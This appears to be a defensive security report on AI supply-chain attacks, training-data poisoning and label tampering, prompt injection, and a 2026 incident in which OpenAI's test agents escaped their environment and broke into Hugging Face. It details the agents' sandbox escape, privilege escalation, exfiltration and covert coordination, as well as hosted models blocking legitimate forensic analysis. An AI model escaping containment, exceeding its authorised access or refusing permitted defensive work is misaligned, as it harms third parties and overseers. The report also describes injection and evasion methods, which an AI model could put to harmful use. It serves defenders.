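In March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. They used credentials stolen through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its release process. The malware collected passwords and cloud keys. Willison (2026) explained in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the second version was enough to trigger the malware, even if no program used LiteLLM.

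Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost twice the usual rate for all versions. Over PyPI's longer period, the rate is about 780 a minute, a little under half the usual rate. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations fetched whatever version was latest.

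*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a login token with control over all of LiteLLM's code. On 21 October the attacker made LiteLLM's own release system build and sign a malicious version.

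People downloaded this version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours, according to figures from the security company Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this version.

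### Pinning, waiting and checking signatures

A company can protect itself from such releases by pinning its packages, which means installing only exact versions it has already approved. It keeps a lock file that lists every package with its version and hash, including those that other packages need. PyPI warns that a list of version numbers without hashes does not provide this protection.

In March, pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software, because LiteLLM had pinned the packages inside it. In October, the images themselves contained the malware. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that even names such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images. A publisher, or an attacker with its access, can point a name at a different image, so the company should pin images by hash as well.

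Pinning does not help if the company approves a malicious version. PyPI therefore recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing anything new. That would have been long enough in both attacks. But fixes for real flaws also arrive three days late, which gives attackers more time to exploit them. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default. If everyone waited, fewer users would be around to notice a bad release, and PyPI would depend more on the researchers who scan new uploads.

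Checking signatures takes little effort but would have worked only against the March attack. The attackers uploaded those versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the official release system. If LiteLLM had already been signing its releases and users had checked, the missing signature would have been a warning. In the October attack, the signature was genuine. A signature identifies the system that built a package but does not show that the package is harmless.

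LiteLLM had also switched to short-lived publishing credentials after March so that a stolen one would soon stop working, but the October attacker did not need to steal one. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed that rule the week of the attack to speed up releases. Wang notes that the attacker had enough access to remove the rule anyway. The owner's long-lived login token was a larger weakness than the relaxed rule.

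### Machines with nothing to steal

Some malicious files and packages will get past all of these checks, so the company should limit what they can reach. Its scripts can open files on a disposable machine that receives a batch, converts it to plain text, writes the results to one folder and shuts down for good. This machine needs no access to the internet or mailboxes, and no password that outlasts the job. The LiteLLM malware would have had little to steal there and no way to send it out.

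A less obvious weakness is that many cloud machines can request a temporary login for themselves from an internal address at the cloud provider. The October malware did this, according to Cornelißen. The company has to block that address or make sure the login gives access to almost nothing.

Isolation slows loading. If a new machine takes two seconds to start, opening 100,000 files one at a time adds about 56 hours, though running 30 machines in parallel would cut this to under two. Opening 100 files on each machine reduces the added time to about 33 minutes, even without running machines in parallel, but then one malicious file can tamper with the other 99. A reasonable compromise is to open attachments from strangers one at a time and plain text in large batches. Engineers also have to keep an internal copy of every package the isolated machine needs, because it cannot download any.

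The same approach works for other parts of the pipeline. After the March attack, LiteLLM planned to run its tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that another compromised scanner could not reach the publishing credentials.

Isolation failures are fairly easy to notice. A script that converts attachments has no reason to contact the internet, so the company should investigate any attempt immediately. If an attempt succeeds, the isolation has failed, and the company should replace every password the machine could have reached.

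### Cleaning steps that change what the data means

A script can change an example's meaning without running any malicious code. Suppose the company adds screenshots of web pages to its training data, because fake login pages often look like real ones. Analysts label the full-size screenshots, and a script then shrinks them from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100 for training.

The simplest way to shrink a picture is to keep one pixel from each 10-by-10 block. A script that does this to a picture of a million pixels keeps 10,000 and ignores the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can change them to form another picture. At full size, the changes may look like faint specks on the page of an online shop, but the small copy shows a bank's login page. An analyst who sees the full-size picture correctly labels it harmless, and the filter, which is trained on the small copy, learns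 to treat the bank's login page as harmless.

Some smoother methods still use only four of the 100 pixels in each block. Averaging all 100 is much safer because each pixel then makes up only 1% of the result, so the attacker would have to alter the screenshot visibly. Averaging needs slightly more computing, and if the filter is already in use, the company also has to retrain it on pictures shrunk the new way. To find pictures that attackers have already planted, the company can shrink each one by both methods and look for large differences between the results.

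Text has similar problems. An email can contain white words on a white background that the script extracts but the analyst does not see. If the filter reads only the first 500 words, an attacker can fill them with ordinary business text and put the phishing link further down. The analyst sees the link and labels the email as phishing, so the filter associates the ordinary text with phishing.

Attackers can also exploit the removal of duplicates. If the script keeps only the oldest of several nearly identical emails, an attacker can send a harmless version first. The phishing version, which differs only in its link, then never enters the training data.

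The best protection is to show analysts exactly what the filter will read. Stripped text and tiny pictures are harder to judge, so analysts who saw only those would make more mistakes. Showing both versions side by side avoids this but takes longer, so the company can do it only when a script finds a large difference between the visible text and the extracted text. Engineers should also keep a small set of examples with known correct output and run it through the scripts after every change. If the output differs and nobody intended it to, someone has made a mistake or tampered with a script.

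### Altered labels

Labels can be wrong because a labeller is careless or dishonest, a script mixes them up, or someone has broken into the supplier. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, was among the victims of the March attack on LiteLLM. Its customers at the time included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected.

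The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor, according to Nolan, while The Record reported a claim of hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor did not confirm either figure. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. None of these reports mentions altered labels, but an intruder who can copy a labelled dataset may also be able to change it, so a customer should check any data that a supplier delivered after a breach began.

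The usual protection against bad labels is to have two people label each example without seeing each other's answers. Suppose every analyst gets 5% of emails wrong. With one label each, 10,000 emails would contain about 500 errors. With two, the analysts would disagree on about 950 emails, which a senior analyst could decide, and both would be wrong on only about 25. This estimate assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. The real number would be higher, because a convincing phishing email can fool both of them. Using two copies of the same AI model works even less well, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Labelling every email twice would take 20,950 judgements, including the senior analyst's, instead of 10,000.

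Duplicate labelling also makes it harder to plant a backdoor. Suppose 2 of the company's 20 labellers work for an attacker, who sends in 1,000 phishing emails containing a trigger phrase. If the company chooses each pair at random, both dishonest labellers will get the same email only about 5 times, far fewer than the 50 to 90 examples that Souly and colleagues needed in their GPT-3.5-turbo experiment. On about 189 other emails, one of the two would disagree with an honest colleague. The company should track disagreements by person as well as by email, because the two dishonest labellers would have unusually many.

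This does not help if an intruder changes the labels after people have entered them. To detect such changes, the company can mix in emails whose correct labels only it knows and check whether they come back with those labels. If an intruder changed 1% of all labels at random, a check with 200 such emails would detect it about 87% of the time. At 0.1%, the chance falls to 18%. The check would miss an intruder who changed only the labels of emails containing a trigger, because the test emails would not contain the trigger.

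To catch that, the company needs a record the intruder cannot change. The labelling tool can hash each batch of labels as soon as a person finishes it and send the hash straight to the company, which checks it against the batch that arrives later. The supplier has to agree to this and adapt its software, and every legitimate correction needs a new hash. The check fails if the intruder controls the labelling tool, so the company should also have its own staff relabel a random sample of each delivery, weighted towards emails whose wording appears nowhere else in the data.

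## The July 2026 break-in through a Hugging Face dataset

From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face and got into its production systems by publishing a malicious dataset on the site. OpenAI later found that the agents were its own. It had been testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws, and the agents searched for the answers. They left their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied their software packages.

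Most of the detail comes from two documents. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions. OpenAI's technical report describes the same days from the attackers' side.

### Two flaws in one loader

Hugging Face runs programs called workers that open each uploaded dataset so that visitors can see the first rows and search the contents. The workers follow the settings that come with the dataset.

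The agents first tried to make a worker contact an internal address at the cloud provider that gives machines temporary logins. According to the security company Elastic, this failed because the loader accepted only web addresses on an approved list. The agents then switched to files on the worker's machine, which the list did not cover.

They found a file disclosure weakness there. HDF5, a format for scientific data, lets a file point to raw data stored in a different file. On 11 July an agent published a dataset that used this feature to point to files on the worker's machine. The worker read those files as ordinary data and returned their contents through the public preview service. The contents included the worker's source code and its environment variables, which held passwords for production systems.

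The attacker's code did not run in this step, so a scanner looking for programs hidden in the upload would have found nothing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described both weaknesses as ways to run code, but the later timeline corrected this.

The second weakness was template injection. A template is text with gaps that a program fills by evaluating short expressions. The loader evaluated expressions in a dataset's settings without limiting what they could do, so an agent could put code where the loader expected a number. Later on 11 July, an agent used this weakness to run its first command on a worker. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

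### From one worker to several clusters

The daily counts in the table come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. They add up to 17,613, the total given in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | The agents reach the internet and take over another organisation's public code-testing program as a base |
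| 10 July | 1,135 | They look for a way in and find 14 Hugging Face users' login tokens in a public dataset |
| 11 July | 7,677 | They read files from a worker, run code on it, take control of other machines and steal an administrator's credential |
| 12 July | 3,892 | They explore the internal network and copy private test material |
| 13 July | 1,130 | They try to change Hugging Face's source code, and Hugging Face cuts off their access |

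Once the agents could run code on a worker, they could contact the cloud provider's internal address without going through the loader. They got the machine's temporary login from it, which let them act as the machine inside its cluster, a group of machines that run a company's programs together.

A storage component in the cluster had permission to start new programs anywhere, and no rule blocked programs that requested full control of the machine they ran on. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* reports that the agents used this to take over 11 machines. They also set their programs to restart automatically, so deleting them was not enough.

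The agents' biggest gain came from a configuration mistake. Hugging Face had given several clusters the same credential for a tool that manages access, and had accidentally assigned that credential to a group with unlimited rights. The agents used it to get administrator access at 22:43 UTC on 11 July, according to noze. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access in multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

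The agents also stole a key for the company's private network and another for signing identity tokens. The signing key let them make valid tokens instead of stealing them.

The agents controlled the compromised workers through ordinary public websites. Every five seconds, a script on each worker fetched a file of commands from a public Hugging Face dataset and uploaded the results there. The agents also used text-sharing sites and more than 100 single-use addresses at a service that records web requests. A filter that blocks disreputable websites would have allowed all of these sites, and blocking one channel would only have moved the traffic to another.

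### What the agents reached and what they left alone

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, an older test from the same research group. One agent encrypted a 16-megabyte archive of private CyberGym material, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. By Hatagale's count, 56 of the recovered actions, or 0.3%, were spent moving data out.

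Hugging Face found no changes to customers' models, datasets, hosted applications or packages. Its own published software still matched the expected hashes. The agents read an internal database of users' searches but did not write to it, and network records rule out bulk copying.

But the damage went beyond customer content. OpenAI reports that the agents also downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's code and collected credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and messaging system.

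Accounts differ on whether the source code was changed. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found write access but no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies of the code). OpenAI says an agent modified a private repository, proposed a change and triggered an automatic build that contacted an outside machine. It adds that the proposal was closed and the branch deleted before the change reached any released software. The two accounts would be consistent if the review covered only what remained in the repository afterwards. Either way, a company checking for tampering should also look at deleted branches and build records.

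The agents could have done much more harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said the agents made every destructive request to the cloud provider in a mode that only simulates the action, according to Fortune (2026). Hatagale adds that the cloud's permission system refused every real change they tried to make there. A defender can't count on an attacker's restraint, so the permission system is the more useful example to follow.

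### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it. It suggested that the model was either a hosted one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one without restrictions. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. Investigators traced this to an account on an outside storage service that the agents had been using, and found Hugging Face credentials among the files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its records also contained the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

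An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, because the test was meant to measure their full ability.

Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' complete records and $100 million of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). It did let outside investigators spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. About 700 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate,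 according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Hugging Face's timeline describes the intruder as a single agent because that is how it looked from inside the network.

### An alert that did not page anyone

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real threats from the daily noise in its machines' security records. The company says this system raised the first alarm by connecting several signals.

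The alarm did not bring a fast response. According to Hatagale, the system detected a coherent attack but did not raise the severity of the alert, so it never paged the on-call staff. noze also says the severity stayed too low, but says the system failed to connect the signals while the attack was under way. Hatagale's account fits better with Hugging Face's statement that connecting the signals revealed the break-in.

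The agents first ran code on a worker on a Saturday and lost access on Monday. They gained administrator access in less than 13 hours, so someone responding within the first few hours might have confined them to a few workers. Neither Hatagale nor noze gives the time of the first alert, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the paging failure and how much from slow detection.

OpenAI also missed a chance to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool at the company detected agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI now says some early signals could have led to a faster response.

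Detecting the attack may not have required AI. Elastic says its existing rules look for several of the agents' actions, such as a worker starting a command program or collecting passwords. But Elastic sells these rules, and its demonstration used made-up data based on public reports. Even if the rules work as well as it says, an attack on this scale would set off many alerts, and someone or something would still have to connect them.

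Hatagale suggests replaying the recorded attack against a company's own defences and counting how many actions happen before an alarm reaches a person. The company should also run ordinary jobs through the same defences, because people will soon ignore an alarm that also goes off for those. A good score would show that the defences catch this attack, but they might miss an attacker who takes a different route.

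### Hosted models refused the forensic work

After the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the attacking agents' logs from the machine they had used as a base and matched them with its platform's records. Analysis agents then went through more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, but nobody did the same job by hand for comparison.

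Hugging Face first tried commercial models hosted by their developers, but the providers' safety systems blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable, and their safeguards did not distinguish between analyzing an exploit and launching one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

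The agents had disguised and encrypted much of their traffic, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. But they had also left their encryption key in the logs, a mistake a more careful attacker would not have made. With help from the open-weight model GLM-5.2, Hugging Face used the key to decode the rest of the traffic and find the remaining secrets. If it had replaced only the secrets from the first search, the other three quarters could still have been in use.

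A provider has good reason to block such requests, because a criminal could ask for the same analysis to improve an exploit. Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it, though it says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Its chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, argues in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that defenders must be able to get nearly the best tools within hours or even minutes. A provider could approve verified security teams in advance, but a company that had not applied would still be blocked during an attack.

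To run a model locally, the company in the phishing example would need suitable computers and someone who had already tried the model on old security logs. It would also have to restrict what the model could do, because an attacker can write instructions into the logs the model reads.

### Ordinary mistakes at unusual speed

Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the break-in was a failure of ordinary security rather than a demonstration of what AI can do. He mainly criticizes OpenAI, which took models trained to find flaws and put them in an environment he considers unfit for hostile code. Hugging Face partly agrees about its own security. It says in its timeline that a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same weaknesses, which included unsafe dataset processing, overly broad access and long-lived credentials.

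But no person directed the individual steps. The agents found new flaws, rebuilt their tools each time a temporary machine disappeared, and returned to earlier ideas when others failed. Most of their actions achieved nothing. On 11 July they averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds. A person entering one command a minute for eight hours a day would need 16 working days to match that day's total. Human attackers also use scripts to work faster, but a script does not normally generate a new approach when the old one fails.

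They were also careless. Elastic lists signs that they were AI, such as repeating actions that had already worked, following a skilful step with a malformed command, and searching for benchmark names. These signs could help investigators recognise other AI attackers but are not a reliable way to block an attack, since better models will probably make fewer such mistakes.

The case shows that AI agents can carry out a break-in on a real company's network, from first access to administrator rights, without human direction. It can't show whether the agents were better than skilled people, because no human team attacked the same network under the same conditions. It also gives no success rate, because Hugging Face is one target with its own mistakes. The agents had a leading AI company's computers and models that criminals could not buy.

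### Which repairs would have stopped the attack

Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure lists most of its repairs, and noze reports another, a block on the cloud provider's login address. The table matches the repairs to the steps of the attack.

| Step | Repair | Effect on a repeat of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's settings disclosed local files and then ran code | Closed both paths in the loader | Stops these two methods, but not a new flaw in the loader |
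| The worker obtained its machine's temporary login | Blocked access to the login address throughout the cluster | Stops the agents from acting as the machine this way |
| The agents started programs with full control of their machines | Tightened the rules on what the clusters will run | Stops this step if the rules reject all such programs |
| The agents used stolen passwords and keys | Cancelled and replaced them | Locks out the thief, but does not prevent another theft |
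| The agents' programs kept restarting | Removed the programs and rebuilt the affected machines | Removes an intruder who is already inside |
| The alert did not page anyone | Made severe alerts page a person within minutes, on any day | Leaves less time for every later step, if the system rates the alert as severe |

The first repair was the most urgent but also the narrowest. An attacker who finds another flaw in the loader will regain access to a worker. The second and third repairs would still help then, because they limit what a compromised worker can reach.

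The shared administrator credential should be replaced with a separate one for each cluster, with only the rights that the access tool needs. A new shared credential with the same unlimited rights would be just as useful to the next thief. The disclosure does not mention splitting up the credential or reducing its rights, although the 27 July timeline recommends narrower access and short-lived credentials in general.

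Hugging Face would find it hard to close the channel that the agents used to get data out, because its workers have to read files from strangers and publish the results. A compromised worker can therefore always publish something. The company in the phishing example does not have this problem, because nobody outside needs to see its prepared data. If it opens files on a disposable, offline machine, the same malicious dataset could still make that machine disclose its files, but those files would contain nothing useful and the attacker could not read them.

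## Protecting the stage where the model analyses data

An attacker without access to the training data or the company's machines can still send emails and watch what happens to them. That is enough to look for phishing emails that the filter lets through, work out what the filter has learned, or write text that the agent follows as instructions.

### Padding an email until it passes

A simple filter that adds up points can illustrate evasion. Suppose a link to a new domain scores 3, urgent wording scores 2, and each ordinary work word, such as "agenda", subtracts 0.5. The filter flags any email that scores 2 or more. A phishing email with both warning signs and two work words scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so the filter flags it. The attacker then adds five more work words, perhaps in a fake signature. The score falls to 3 + 2 − 3.5 = 1.5 and the email passes, although the link is as dangerous as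 before.

The attacker does not need to know the points. They can send versions of an email with more and more padding and see which ones people open, because each version contains an invisible picture that the recipient's mail program fetches from the attacker's server. An attacker who has a copy of the model can instead use a program to calculate the change that maximises the model's error, as Duddu and colleagues describe.

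The company can prevent this attack by forbidding negative points, because then nothing the attacker adds can lower the score. The table assumes that the points for the two warning signs stay the same.

| Email | Work words | Score with negative points | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing with both signs | 2 | 4, flagged | 5, flagged |
| The same email, padded | 7 | 1.5, passes | 5, flagged |
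| A colleague's urgent request | 3 | 0.5, passes | 2, flagged |
| A supplier's link to its new website | 4 | 1, passes | 3, flagged |

The last two rows show genuine emails that the filter used to pass because of their work words and now flags. If 50 of every 1,000 genuine emails have a warning sign and enough work words to have passed before, the filter now flags all 50. Raising the threshold to 3 would clear the urgent requests, but also a phishing email that combines urgent wording with a link to an old website the attacker has broken into. A better compromise is to keep the negative points for work words only for senders whose identity the mail system has verified and with whom staff already correspond. An attacker would then have to steal such a sender's account to benefit from padding an email with work words.

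Attackers can still remove or hide the warning signs, for example by putting the urgent wording in a picture. Natanzi and Tang list other disguises, including unusual Unicode characters and altered word boundaries. The company should convert look-alike letters to standard ones before scoring. It can also add padded phishing emails to the training data, but a fixed collection may not help much. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when training kept generating new attacks against the current model.

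Evasion often leaves a trace in the filter's scores, because an attacker who stops padding an email as soon as it passes will produce many emails that score just below the threshold. When staff report phishing that the filter missed, analysts should check emails with those scores first.

### Copying the filter and recovering its training data

If the filter told senders their exact scores, an attacker could learn the points for every feature from three emails with one feature each. Verdicts alone reveal nearly as much. An attacker can start with an email that has a link and no work words, then add one work word per email until one passes, which takes three words. An email with only urgent wording needs one work word, and an email with both a link and urgent wording needs seven. After 14 emails, the attacker knows how many work words each kind of phishing email needs to pass.

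A real filter uses thousands of features, so attackers automate the process. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers query a model repeatedly and use its answers to train a substitute that behaves like it. They can then test phishing emails on the substitute without alerting the company. Duddu and colleagues point out that attackers could also share the work. Someone searching for an input that evades a model usually throws away the failed attempts, but another attacker could use those attempts and the model's answers to copy it.

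A model's answers can also reveal records from its training data. Models often fit the examples they trained on more closely than new ones, so an unusually confident verdict on an email suggests that the email was in the training data. Working this out from the model's answers is called membership inference, and it could tell a phishing gang that someone at the company had already reported its latest email. Language models can leak more, because they sometimes reproduce whole passages of training text. Natanzi and Tang say this is most likely for text that is rare, duplicated or over-represented.

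**Rate limits** slow an attacker who is trying to copy the filter by querying it. If copying it takes 50,000 answers and each sender can get 100 a day, one sender needs 500 days, but 500 senders need only one day. The company should therefore count queries by group, using signs such as shared sending servers. It should also avoid giving outsiders scores or explanations. These measures don't help much if the filter is a commercial product, because the attacker can buy the same product and query it privately.

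**Differential privacy** limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record. Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ by one email. A training method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible trained models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

Engineers usually achieve a slightly weaker version of this by capping each email's effect on the parameters and adding random noise during training. A small ε gives strong protection. If an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a certain email was in the training data, access to the trained model can raise that estimate to at most 52.5% with ε = 0.1, 73% with ε = 1, and 99.97% with ε = 8.

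The noise makes the filter less accurate, especially on new scams with few examples. The protection also weakens when a secret appears in several emails, so a secret in ten emails has a guarantee of only 10ε. Differential privacy does not stop anyone from copying the filter, because imitating the filter's general behaviour is enough.

The agent can leak data that was never used for training. Natanzi and Tang stress that each place where data is stored needs its own protection. Before the agent retrieves a document, the company should check whether the person asking is allowed to see it. The company should also keep passwords out of the agent's standing instructions.

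### Why a language model obeys its data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that language models cannot use this solution. A model receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. He thinks there may never be a complete fix.

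Developers put labels around the user's messages, the model's reasoning and the results of its tools to mark where each piece of text came from. They also train the model to give some labels more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on identical passages that differed only in their labels, so the probe could learn only how the model represents a label.

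They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any labels and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's text. The model was recognising its reasoning by style, and the label made almost no difference. In a separate experiment, they planted fake reasoning in prompts to get models to comply with harmful requests. This worked 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time when they reworded the fakes to keep the argument but remove the style. An attacker can thus give text the authority of a trusted source by imitating that source's style.

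### How the text reaches the agent

The phishing agent reads every flagged email, so a stranger can write to it directly. A message might include a fake note from the company's security team saying that the email is part of an approved exercise and that the agent should close the alert.

Logs are a less obvious route for attackers. They record text that outsiders choose, such as the user name entered in a failed login. An attacker can enter a sentence instead of a name, and an agent that investigates the failed logins will read it.

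Many agents also search a collection of documents and add the closest matches to the text the model reads, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add one document can write it to match a question the agent is likely to ask. Suppose the phishing agent looks up similar alerts that analysts have closed. The attacker first gets analysts to clear a few suspicious-looking but harmless emails from a new domain. When a real phishing email arrives from the same domain, the agent retrieves the earlier cases as evidence that the sender is safe. This poisoned retrieval requires no retraining, and none of the emails contains an instruction that a filter could find. Natanzi and Tang recommend approved sources, provenance labels and checks on how old a document is. The company could also let the agent retrieve only cases that an analyst has chosen as examples, though the agent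 would then find fewer useful cases.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report a successful attack on a working system by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The target was an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and talked to customers in a chat program. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then sent the real agent a message with invented details that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. GPT-Red also got it to cancel another customer's order. Limiting the number of messages to the real agent would have done little to prevent the attack, because GPT-Red had practised on the simulation.

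### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known injections, but a real attacker who fails will try something else. Nasr and colleagues imitated such attackers with programs that proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the best attempts, and with a competition for more than 500 people. They tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden answers. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

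One defence, Spotlighting, marks which parts of the text to trust. Attackers got past it as little as 1% of the time with fixed injections, but more than 95% of the time with adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed injections to 96% with adaptive ones. On a subset of the tests, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

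These conditions were severe, because the researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, when they attacked detectors, gave the search program the detector's confidence score. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a weaker attacker, who learned only how often an injection worked and had six rounds to improve it. The table gives the results for agents that used GPT-4o-mini, an older model.

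| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed injections | Success of adaptive injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters text that looks like an injection | 0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text that looks like an injection | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Removes injected text with a language model | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts the agent to actions that fit the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

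Nasr and colleagues had reached a 71% attack success rate against PIGuard, so PIGuard's protection depends heavily on how much the attacker can learn and on the model behind it. But even the weaker attacker more than doubled the success rate against every defence in the table.

Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use, did far better than the filters. Its developers' own attacks succeeded in roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of cases, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Ma and colleagues, who were outsiders, unsurprisingly succeeded more often, in 7.7% of cases.

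### Newer models resist more, but so do attackers improve

Developers have also made the models themselves harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to fool 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was fooled at least sometimes, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

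OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against several defending models at once. It rewarded GPT-Red for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in a copy of the competition's scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. On other kinds of attack and task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attempts. Wallace and colleagues conclude that robustness is far from solved.

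*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes the most demanding recent test. It used 16 attacking agents that shared notes and could test up to 320 injections per scenario. Each injection had to make the target take a harmless action unrelated to its task, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor. The researchers chose harmless actions so that a model could not pass just by recognising a dangerous request.

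The strongest target, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every injection in 66 of 100 scenarios. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted every injection in only one. Resistance also depended on the attacker's ability. Within the first 150 tries, Gemini 4 Argon resisted attackers built on weaker Gemini models in all 100 scenarios, but resisted attackers built on itself in only 87. A company whose agent withstands today's attacks should therefore test it again whenever a stronger model comes out.

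The competition counted successes per attempt, while Google's test counted a scenario as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 320 would succeed about 80% of the time. Google's measure is therefore more useful for judging the risk from an attacker who needs to get through only once. Google also switched off the protections that normally surround its Gemini models, so its figures describe the models alone, not the finished products.

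### Limiting what the agent can do after reading

Filters and training make an injection less likely to work, while other designs limit what a successful one can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs, and the table applies four of them to the phishing agent.

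| Design | How the phishing agent would work | What a malicious email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | It chooses its steps before opening the email and cannot add any | Change what it searches for or writes within those steps |
| Isolated readers | A separate model without tools reads each email and can return only "phishing", "harmless" or "unsure" | Get the wrong verdict on itself |
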